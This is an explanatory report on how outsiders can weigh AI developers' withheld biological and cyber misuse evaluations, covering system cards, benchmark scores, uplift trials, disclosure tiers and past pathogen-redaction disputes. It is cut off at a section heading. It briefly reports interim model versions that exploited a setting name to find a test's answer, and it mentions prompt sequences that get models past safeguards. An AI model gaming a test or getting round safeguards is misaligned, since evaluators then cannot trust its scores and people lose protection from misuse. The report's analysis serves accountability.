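# Withheld Evidence of AI Misuse Risk: How Outsiders Can Weigh Biological and Cyber Findings They Cannot Inspect

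## What are misuse findings, and which parts of them does the public not see?

Companies that build advanced AI models, and some government institutes, test whether those models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. A misuse finding is a test result or observation about how far an AI system could help, or has helped, someone cause serious harm on purpose. Developers publish many of these findings in a system card, the report released with a new model (some companies call it a model card or model report). They withhold some of the evidence, mostly because publishing it could help people cause that harm.

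Most people who rely on the findings did not help produce them. Scientists need the evidence to check a result, repeat it and build a better test. Courts need it to decide whether a company or a state agency met its legal duties. Regulators need it to decide whether to restrict a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that thorough reporting protects governments from too much caution as well as too little. The public needs the evidence to judge whether to trust a company that calls its own product safe.

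### Where the findings come from

The cheapest test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program can give to any model and mark automatically. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about the practical problems of laboratory work. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make it simple to compare models, but what they measure is far removed from actual harm. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark, leaves out whatever its makers thought too sensitive to publish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 58.6% and 78.2% on that benchmark's chemistry questions for the models it compares, where guessing would yield 25%, and adds that a high score does not by itself show that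 a model could help anyone build a weapon.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They question the model at length, ask it to plan experiments or break into a network, and then judge how useful it was. According to Zhang, Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's output without producing truly new ideas. Such judgments depend a good deal on who the experts were and what they had to work with, and the public gets only a summary of the experts' opinions.

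Controlled trials come closer to the question people care about because they measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as web search. One group gets the model and the other gets only the ordinary tools. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, cited by Zhang, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts worked on with nominees from over 30 countries, notes that a study of actual weapons work could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to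 argue that skill at the stand-in carries over to weapons work.

Some findings come from developers monitoring how customers use their models, rather than from tests. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported. Unlike benchmark results, this evidence concerns real people and their purposes. But it covers only the users whom the company noticed, and it sits in private accounts that outsiders cannot normally open.

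### One finding, from test to decision

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Readers can trace one of its results most of the way to a decision using OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) and Infobae's news report *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

The work starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called High for biology and chemistry. The system card for an earlier model, GPT-5, described that level as meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. Developers generally publish this much, but they tend to be vague about who the attacker might be. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve developers and found that Magic's cyber scenario involved a talented computer science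 undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.

In the addendum, OpenAI names eight biological and chemical tests, including one of biorisk knowledge that it developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. System cards usually give a test's name, maker and format, and often the number of questions, but they seldom include the questions themselves. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no sample questions in any of them.

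The raw results are the model's answers, in this case 32 attempts at each question, but the public sees only percentages. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the biorisk questions and got 78.3% right. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. The two have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. The 15-point gap in correct answers is therefore presumably due to refusals, not to a difference in what the models know.

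To estimate the ability that safety training may hide, OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This adjusted score was 85.0%, above the company's indicative line of 80% for High capability, while the unadjusted score was just below the line. OpenAI went by the adjusted score, the more cautious of the two. With the adjustment, the model passed the line on three of four tests. OpenAI added that the tests measure particular abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity for biological harm. Developers normally publish conclusions like this, but they don't state what result would have changed their minds. Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of that kind in the three reports either.

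High is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at High and sells it only to organisations it approves, which must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who has access. The release decision is the most public step because customers encounter it directly.

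### Four things an outsider may lack

The *data* are the questions, the answers and whatever else the testers measured, and danger is not always the reason they are missing. For one test of GPT-6.2, the model family it released in November 2026, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to the system card passage reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Unpublished results make a good test because they cannot have been in the model's training data, but outsiders cannot look them up either. In cybersecurity, data are often withheld only temporarily. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that one flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular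 mobile operating system, but it could not report where the flaw was because the flaws were still going through private disclosure.

A score depends on details of the method that the public may not see, including the number of attempts, the tools, the prompts and the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability, known as elicitation. Format alone can change the result. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader with only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models on this test. Small errors are also hard to spot from outside. On the day it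 released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered a SecureBio score in the GPT-6 Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had web search switched on and the comparison models' runs did not.

The public may never get access to the model version that was tested. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI gave it several variants on 26 October, three weeks before the public release, including one with no biological safeguards. One early variant lacked the separate filters that normally screen biological requests, and testers found that the model itself rarely refused a set of requests it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary customer who tried the same requests would have noticed nothing wrong. McCaslin and colleagues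 concede that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat a result, since the model version and the test may both be private.

Even a reader who had every answer would need to know the standard for calling a model dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). A month later it revised its threshold for novel weapons, a change covered in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), so a reader comparing a July verdict with an autumn one would need to check whether the same threshold applied. Other developers judge risk by comparison with existing models. Beam's developers rated its biological risk "Limited" because it adds little to what models that anyone can download already offer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also compares its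 model with other open models and places it at or below their level. A relative standard like this can clear a model that would fail an absolute one, and each new open release makes it easier to meet.

### Capability claims and inability claims

A capability claim is that a model can do something dangerous, or that testers cannot rule this out, while an inability claim is that the model cannot do it. One good demonstration can establish that a model can complete a task, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped too early.

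Developers commonly make the weaker kind of capability claim, "we cannot rule it out". OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar decision at Anthropic over Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Such claims are about the limits of the developer's own knowledge, so outsiders can hardly refute them. Developers may make them out of caution or to avoid a harder question.

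Inability claims carry more weight in a release decision, and they rest on a long chain of assumptions, any of which an honest developer could get wrong. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out these assumptions. The red team must have worked out how users could cause harm, and must be about as good at this as the users are. It must have designed proxy tasks that any model able to carry out the harm would pass. The model must fail those tasks even after extra training aimed at them, and that training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use.

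Inability was the usual argument for safety in the field's early years, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls such arguments "core to safety cases so far". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that they would not last, because more capable models would cross the thresholds and developers would have to argue instead that their safeguards hold. That has largely happened. In February 2026, in a passage that Zhang quotes, Anthropic wrote that "a clear rule-out" of the next threshold after Claude Opus 4.6 might soon be "difficult or impossible". By November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra while classing it as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy, so the company no longer claims inability in that field.

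System cards still include inability claims, often in a single line. An invented example is "In our evaluations, the model did not reach our threshold for meaningful uplift to novices." The table covers this sentence phrase by phrase. Most of the items in its middle column also appear on McCaslin and colleagues' checklist for model reports.

| Words in the sentence | What a reader would need in order to test them | What is missing otherwise |
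|---|---|---|
| "In our evaluations" | The number of questions, an example, and who marked the answers | Data |
| "the model" | The exact version, and which safeguards were active during the test | Access, method |
| "did not reach" | The score, its margin of error, the number of runs, and the effort that went into elicitation | Data, method |
| "our threshold" | The score that would have counted as reaching it, and whether the developer fixed it before the test | Standard |
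| "meaningful uplift" | The comparison: web search, textbooks, or other models that anyone can download | Standard |
| "to novices" | The training, time and money that the developer has in mind | Standard |

Little in the right-hand part of this list is dangerous to publish. The size of a test, the margin of error and the passing score would barely help an attacker. An example question might be more useful to one, and for such cases McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the sensitive detail to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

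### How much goes unreported

Bengio and colleagues identify several gaps in the evidence on biological and chemical risk. Evaluators report their results in varying detail, or the results are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns". Much of the relevant data is classified, particularly data on states' use of AI. They also raise a problem that disclosure would not solve: most evaluations test one tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several, and it is unclear whether the published tests overstate or understate the danger.

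The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven developers in mid-2025 and found that the detail they published varied widely. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 122 pages and covered more than ten biological and chemical evaluations with human and AI baselines. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported theirs in moderate detail. Meta mentioned expert tests of Llama 4 but gave no numbers. The institute found no reported tests of this kind for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu's GLM-4. A gap in a card can mean that the developer found something too sensitive to publish or that it never ran the test, and outsiders can't tell which unless the developer says.

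## Why are results withheld, and when is the reason a good one?

Developers who explain a gap in a system card usually say the missing material would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and sometimes that is true. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for this danger, "information hazard," which he defined as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

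### How true information can do harm

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, classified information hazards partly by the kind of information shared. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea alone can also be dangerous. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Sometimes it helps just to learn that something can be done.

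An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and does not know which would work, so a list of the methods that worry experts saves a long search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. Japan inferred from the Geneva ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. If those accounts are right, neither Japan nor al-Qaeda needed technical detail to get started.

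Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. His paper only catalogues information hazards, though, and he expressly declined to weigh their harms against the benefits of openness. Much biological knowledge is an information hazard to some degree, so giving a result that label does not settle whether to publish it.

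### What an item adds, and for whom

To decide whether to withhold an item, Lewis and colleagues suggest weighing how much it would add to an attacker's ability to cause harm, beyond what is already widely available, against how much its release would help people who check claims or build defences. An item helps an attacker more if it is the hardest missing piece of a method, and less if several other hard pieces are still missing.

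The harm from publishing also depends on who the attackers are. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if they are few and highly skilled, since they already know it or soon will. But if they are many and unskilled, it may give them a step they would never have managed alone. Developers' biological thresholds often concern novices, so "they would find it anyway" is a weaker reason to publish biological findings.

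Four items from a typical evaluation come out differently.

Anyone checking a claim needs at least the *score*, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it. At most, it suggests which model to try, and companies already advertise their models' scientific ability. The one real exception is a capable model with weak safeguards, where naming the model amounts to recommending it.

Whether a *task example* is harmless depends on the question. The developer can usually remove the dangerous part, such as the name of a virus, and still let readers see whether the test is about textbook facts or the practical problems of laboratory work. Publishing a question may spoil it for later tests, but losing one out of several hundred does little harm to the test.

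A *full threat model* describes the route an attacker would take and the points where they would need help, so publishing it would save an attacker the work of finding them. Specialists need the full model to judge whether the tests fit the danger, but general readers mostly need to know how much training, time and money the attacker is assumed to have, which a developer can publish without revealing the route.

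A *working method*, such as a laboratory procedure that succeeds or a series of prompts that gets a model past its safeguards, would be the best evidence because others could repeat the result. It is also what an attacker wants, so the case for keeping it from the public is strong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, turned this sort of reasoning into a scheme. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* came out of discussions with experts and reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member companies. It sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them, and for eight of these the appropriate audience may depend on the result.

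| Tier | Who sees it | Items with a fixed place | Items that may move with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, methods and results for public benchmarks, profile of participants, study limitations | Models tested, task examples, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks: government agencies, chosen researchers, other developers, key vendors | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis of results, outline of the techniques used to raise a model's performance |
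| 3 | Only those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

Much of this agrees with the test above. The Forum puts scores and redacted examples in the first tier, threat models in the second and exploitable weaknesses in the third. It would have developers name a vulnerable model if the public can already use it, so that outside security experts could help fix the problem.

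It is more doubtful that elicitation techniques, the methods for raising a model's performance, belong in the second tier, where the Forum puts them. The Forum admits in a footnote that many experts want these techniques public and that it could not find a consensus. It suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, and even that would help readers weigh a claim that a model cannot do something.

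The details a developer can publish or withhold include the four that an outsider most needs: the models, the examples, the analysis and the findings. A developer can show all four after a reassuring result. If the model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level, so the public sees less of the more alarming results.

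This is reasonable because an alarming evaluation contains more that an attacker could use. But an outside check also becomes more valuable, because the finding may lead to restrictions on customers and perhaps new laws. The scheme gives more weight to preventing misuse. It is meant to be precautionary, and would allow an item to be shared more widely only with high confidence that no hazard follows. If developers apply the scheme consistently, someone who sees that a developer published examples for its last model but none for the new one may guess that the new results are more alarming.

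The Forum also reports that "some experts" think inability claims need more openness than capability claims. A test that found no dangerous ability should contain less that is dangerous to publish, and outsiders need the detail to review a claim of safety. A false claim of safety is also the more serious mistake, because the developer may release the model without safeguards it needs, whereas a false claim of danger only adds unnecessary ones. The argument that these tests are safer to publish assumes that their results were right. If poor elicitation hid an ability, the published tasks might be more useful to an attacker than the developer believed. That risk is modest, though, and on balance the experts' view seems correct.

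### The bird flu dispute

Biologists fought publicly over the same problem in 2011 and 2012. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Fouchier publicly described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

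The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board could only advise (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The journals held the papers back. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

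Redaction made sense only if health officials and flu researchers could still get the missing details. The US government said it was working on a secure way to share them. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. Their report, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), concluded that redaction was not viable. The methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the authors had removed. There was also no practical way to decide who should receive the missing details, and in which countries, or to keep them confidential afterwards.

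The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so they gave little immediate help to an attacker. It also argued that knowing the mutations might improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and that American redactions could damage the international cooperation this monitoring depends on. The minority thought Fouchier's data were directly usable and doubted that surveillance systems could benefit soon. They also feared that the laboratory mutations would distract from more important ones in nature.

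Both papers appeared in 2012. Supporters of publication could say that the initial alarm had been too strong and that the proposed remedy could never have worked. Critics could point out that a third of the board's voting members still thought the Fouchier paper too dangerous to publish, and argue that scientists should have weighed the risks before doing the experiments. Lewis and colleagues regard the argument as largely unresolved, but both camps on the board agreed that there needed to be a controlled way to share sensitive findings with people who have a legitimate use for them.

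The majority changed its mind partly because of clarifications in the papers and partly because of unpublished epidemiological data and a classified briefing. The public therefore had to take the second verdict on trust, as it had the first. Publication was also not quite complete, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that the board wanted some information it had heard from Fouchier kept out of the paper.

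Biology has a presumption in favour of publication that AI developers do not share. The board supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. US policy since 1985 has also given basic research only two options, open publication or classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, and editors have almost always chosen to publish. A biologist who wants to omit a method must persuade an editor, and perhaps a government panel, to make an exception. An AI company owns its results and can omit what it likes from its own report, so a sceptical reader may never examine its argument that the results are hazardous.

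### Hazards that expire and hazards that last

Software flaws are easier to handle because someone can fix them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and publishes the details after a fix or a set time. Attackers can still use the flaw against people who have not updated, but it becomes less useful to them, and outsiders can eventually see whether the finding was real. A developer can also log its unpublished flaws now so that the public can check them later. The Frontier Model Forum takes the same approach to specific weaknesses in AI models. It would allow developers to share them more widely after a patch or after a period such as 12 months.

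Nobody can patch a dangerous pathogen. A method for making one that works today will probably still work in ten years, and Lewis and colleagues note that it may become more dangerous as the techniques it needs get cheaper. Some findings include both a flaw that can be fixed and information that stays dangerous. If a company's chatbot gives out a hazardous procedure, the company can repair the chatbot and then report that its safeguards failed, but the procedure must stay secret. If people have already downloaded the model, the company can't repair their copies.

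Medicine can sometimes end a biological hazard, and with it the reason to withhold a finding. In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule so that two papers on a new botulinum toxin could omit the toxin's genetic sequence. The papers reported that no existing antitoxin could neutralise it. Scientific American reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences.

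The secrecy extended to people who might have helped. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher at Hannover Medical School, had repeatedly asked Stephen Arnon, who co-wrote the papers, for the sequence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first requested the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014, a spokesman told NPR. When other laboratories finally tested the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, according to CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*. The original claim of danger was therefore mistaken, and withholding the evidence had helped delay its correction. The condition for release was also partly self-defeating, because the journal was waiting for an antitoxin while few laboratories had what they needed to develop one.

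### Other reasons for the same blank page

Bostrom's catalogue includes hazards to the owner of the information as well as to the public, such as losing intellectual property to a rival or being embarrassed by the truth. AI companies have these worries too, and the Forum's scheme mixes them with public safety. It puts some test methods in the second tier because they are proprietary, and it lists proprietary concerns among its reasons for keeping training data private. A contract with a test supplier may also forbid publication. Lawyers may fear that a candid account of a model's abilities will turn up in a lawsuit, and a team may not want to reveal how small or hurried its test was.

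Some of these motives are legitimate. A company that has paid for a good test has a fair interest in keeping it private, and a test is soon useless once its questions leak. But none of these motives is a reason to believe that the withheld material is dangerous. A company may cite safety because it sounds better than admitting that a contract forbids disclosure or that it ran the test only once.

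- **The kind of item.** Hazard can explain a missing protocol, but not a missing sample size or passing score.
- **The direction of the claim.** Hazard is a poor excuse for thin evidence that a model is safe, if the model really is as incapable as the developer believes.
- **Who else may look.** A real hazard is a reason to keep an item from the public, and a much weaker one to keep it from a government laboratory with proper security. A developer that refuses both probably has another reason as well.
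- **An end date.** A software flaw should come with one. For a biological method, the developer can at least name what would have to change.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Singapore Consensus* that a company may gain by warning its competitors if it finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, because otherwise everyone suffers the harm. They make an exception for methods of drawing out more dangerous abilities, which could be sensitive. A developer that claims to have found a grave danger but has warned neither its rivals nor a government is therefore behaving oddly.

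Outside endorsements of secrecy also need checking. A commentary published with the botulinum papers said that the authors had consulted government agencies and received approval to publish without the sequences. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* later corrected this, stating that the US government had neither approved nor disapproved publication and had not recommended withholding the sequence. Readers of the commentary would have credited the government with a decision that the authors and the journal made.

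### The case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy, whose case Lewis and colleagues summarise, argue that it weakens defence more than attack. Researchers need to share knowledge freely to find out which threats are real and deal with them quickly, and censorship may only push worrying work out of sight. People who have not been told about a danger are also more likely to cause an accident. The botulinum affair supports much of this argument. A late attempt at secrecy is even worse, because the dispute over whether to publish draws attention to what the censors want to hide. This happened with bird flu, when a virus whose details the board was trying to keep quiet made headlines around the world.

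The usual reply is that a secret kept too long may delay a vaccine or leave a false alarm uncorrected, but someone can put that right later, whereas nobody can recall a published method. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about the size of a hazard is normally a reason for caution. They concede that secrecy may be unreliable protection, but think openness "may be even worse". For them, the right choice depends on the worst plausible case. They lean towards at least limited disclosure for botulinum toxin, which would be hard to spread widely as a terror weapon, but would demand a much stronger reason to publish research that might help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox.

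AI may weaken one argument for withholding methods, which is that unskilled people could not find them on their own. Where a capable model could help them do so, secrecy delays them less than it once did, and defenders need the information sooner. This does not mean companies should publish working methods, since the same novices could read them.

The better arguments against secrecy mostly support showing the evidence to more of the right people. Rummel did not need the toxin's sequence to be on the open web, and flu researchers could have used a private channel had one existed. Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for such arrangements, including ways to verify who gets access. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes secure platforms with several levels of access and a record of who has looked at what. The 2012 Geneva meeting raised the practical objection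 that somebody has to build the channel, decide who may use it and keep its contents from leaking, which is hard to do in the middle of a dispute.

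## What can an outsider check in a published biology finding?

Most biologists have no secure way to see the withheld material, so they work from the system card that a developer publishes with its model. With a good card, they can recalculate scores, compare them with other laboratories' results and check whether the conclusion follows. It is much harder to tell whether a high score means that someone could make a weapon.

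### Where the developers' claims stand

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The system card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, describes this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence, the same reason the company later gave for GPT-5. Fourteen months after ChatGPT Agent's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again treats the model as High as a precaution. It places Astra below Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all of the engineering without human intervention.

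Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons for well-funded teams, and a model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts they would otherwise need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. The company says that the CB-1 judgement is hard to make with full confidence and that it holds the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty".

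Both companies therefore claim that their models can help novices but not experts. A mistake in the claim about experts would be more serious, so readers should check that claim most carefully.

### Redoing the sums

OpenAI published enough detail about its four tests for High capability that a reader can redo part of the analysis. In all four, the model has to solve practical problems in laboratory work. OpenAI compares each score with a threshold based on how human experts did.

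| Test | Questions | Experts behind the line | Line | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Number not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

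Astra passes two of the tests on its uncorrected score, and a third only when OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. That correction is generous, because the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. A reader can apply a stricter correction by leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does. Astra's score on the tacit knowledge test is then about 86%, which is still a pass, and the results on the other three tests don't change.

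An outsider can also compare OpenAI's results with SecureBio's. SecureBio ran a pre-release version of Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and reported a score of 57.8%, excluding refusals. OpenAI's figures come to about 60% on the same basis. This agreement makes a large scoring error unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the test is a good one, because both runs used the same questions.

Three passes out of four is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning models now score so well that the tests hardly distinguish between them. It is considering retiring both. Astra passes one of the remaining two and fails the other. OpenAI does not say what it would have concluded from two passes.

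The tests for Critical capability are newer and harder to judge. In three of the four, the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses. In the fourth, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, it predicts how well altered viral shells will assemble. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four. It came closest on the Dyno test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, while a freely available protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version, trained not to refuse, on the other three tests. That version did better than the ordinary model on two and worse on one, but stayed below the threshold on all three, so refusals do not seem to be hiding a Critical capability on those tests.

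OpenAI writes that setting the thresholds is difficult, and it based those for the three new tests largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A reader who would have set them lower can at least see how far the scores are from a threshold of their own.

OpenAI found a flaw in one of its older Critical tests that outsiders could not have detected from the scores, which were all they had. The model had to pick out the one protein design in a set of five that binds its target, without being told that there was only one. OpenAI read the transcripts and saw that some interim versions of the model had learned there was only one from the name of a setting in the test software. It reported the flaw and retired the test.

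Outsiders can sometimes supply information that a developer left out. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the virologists took a harder version of one test than the model did. Outsiders can't fill the gap when a report leaves out the model's own results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's overview for the later Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving their results, and found several cases of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer card for Claude Opus 4.5.

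Readers should also be careful when comparing companies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's threshold for a notable score is the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's is 31%, an estimate of what the best fifth of experts achieve. Even one company's scores can change when it updates its software. When Anthropic recently changed how it runs this test, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic regards such differences as meaningless, and readers should treat a gap of three or four points between two companies' models the same way.

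### What a high score is worth

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's reported tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found nothing published about such tests by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

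Benchmarks usually come with published example questions, which makes them the easiest tests for outsiders to interpret, but models soon score too high for them to be informative. In early 2023, models were below the expert level on most public multiple-choice biology tests. By mid-2025, they were well above it on most and close to a perfect score. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test an exception and the most informative of the common benchmarks. Since then, Astra and Mythos 5.1 have both scored more than two and a half times the expert average on that test.

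Saturation matters because these tests are much better at ruling danger out than at showing it. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on an easy test of biological knowledge probably adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous. The questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard. In ProtocolQA, for example, the model has to find mistakes inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could download the correct version. Once every leading model passes, the tests can no longer rule danger out.

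Ho and Berg could say much less about the other tests because the developers gave so little detail about them. One example they cite is from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic ran a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and set a fivefold uplift as the threshold for "significant additional risk".

A multiple like this means very little without its baseline. A fivefold uplift could raise a group's success rate from 20% to 100%, or from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both might be alarming, the second if very many people are trying, but they call for different responses. Anthropic did give a baseline, 25% for people with only the internet. Five times that is 125%, so the threshold makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme.

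The marking scheme may well contain something hazardous, but the range of scores almost certainly does not. Ho and Berg doubted that worry about hazards could explain all such omissions. For tests that developers do not describe publicly, Ho and Berg could do little more than take the companies' word, even for the companies that had shared the most. They did not think the published tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger.

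### When the verdict rests on a few experts

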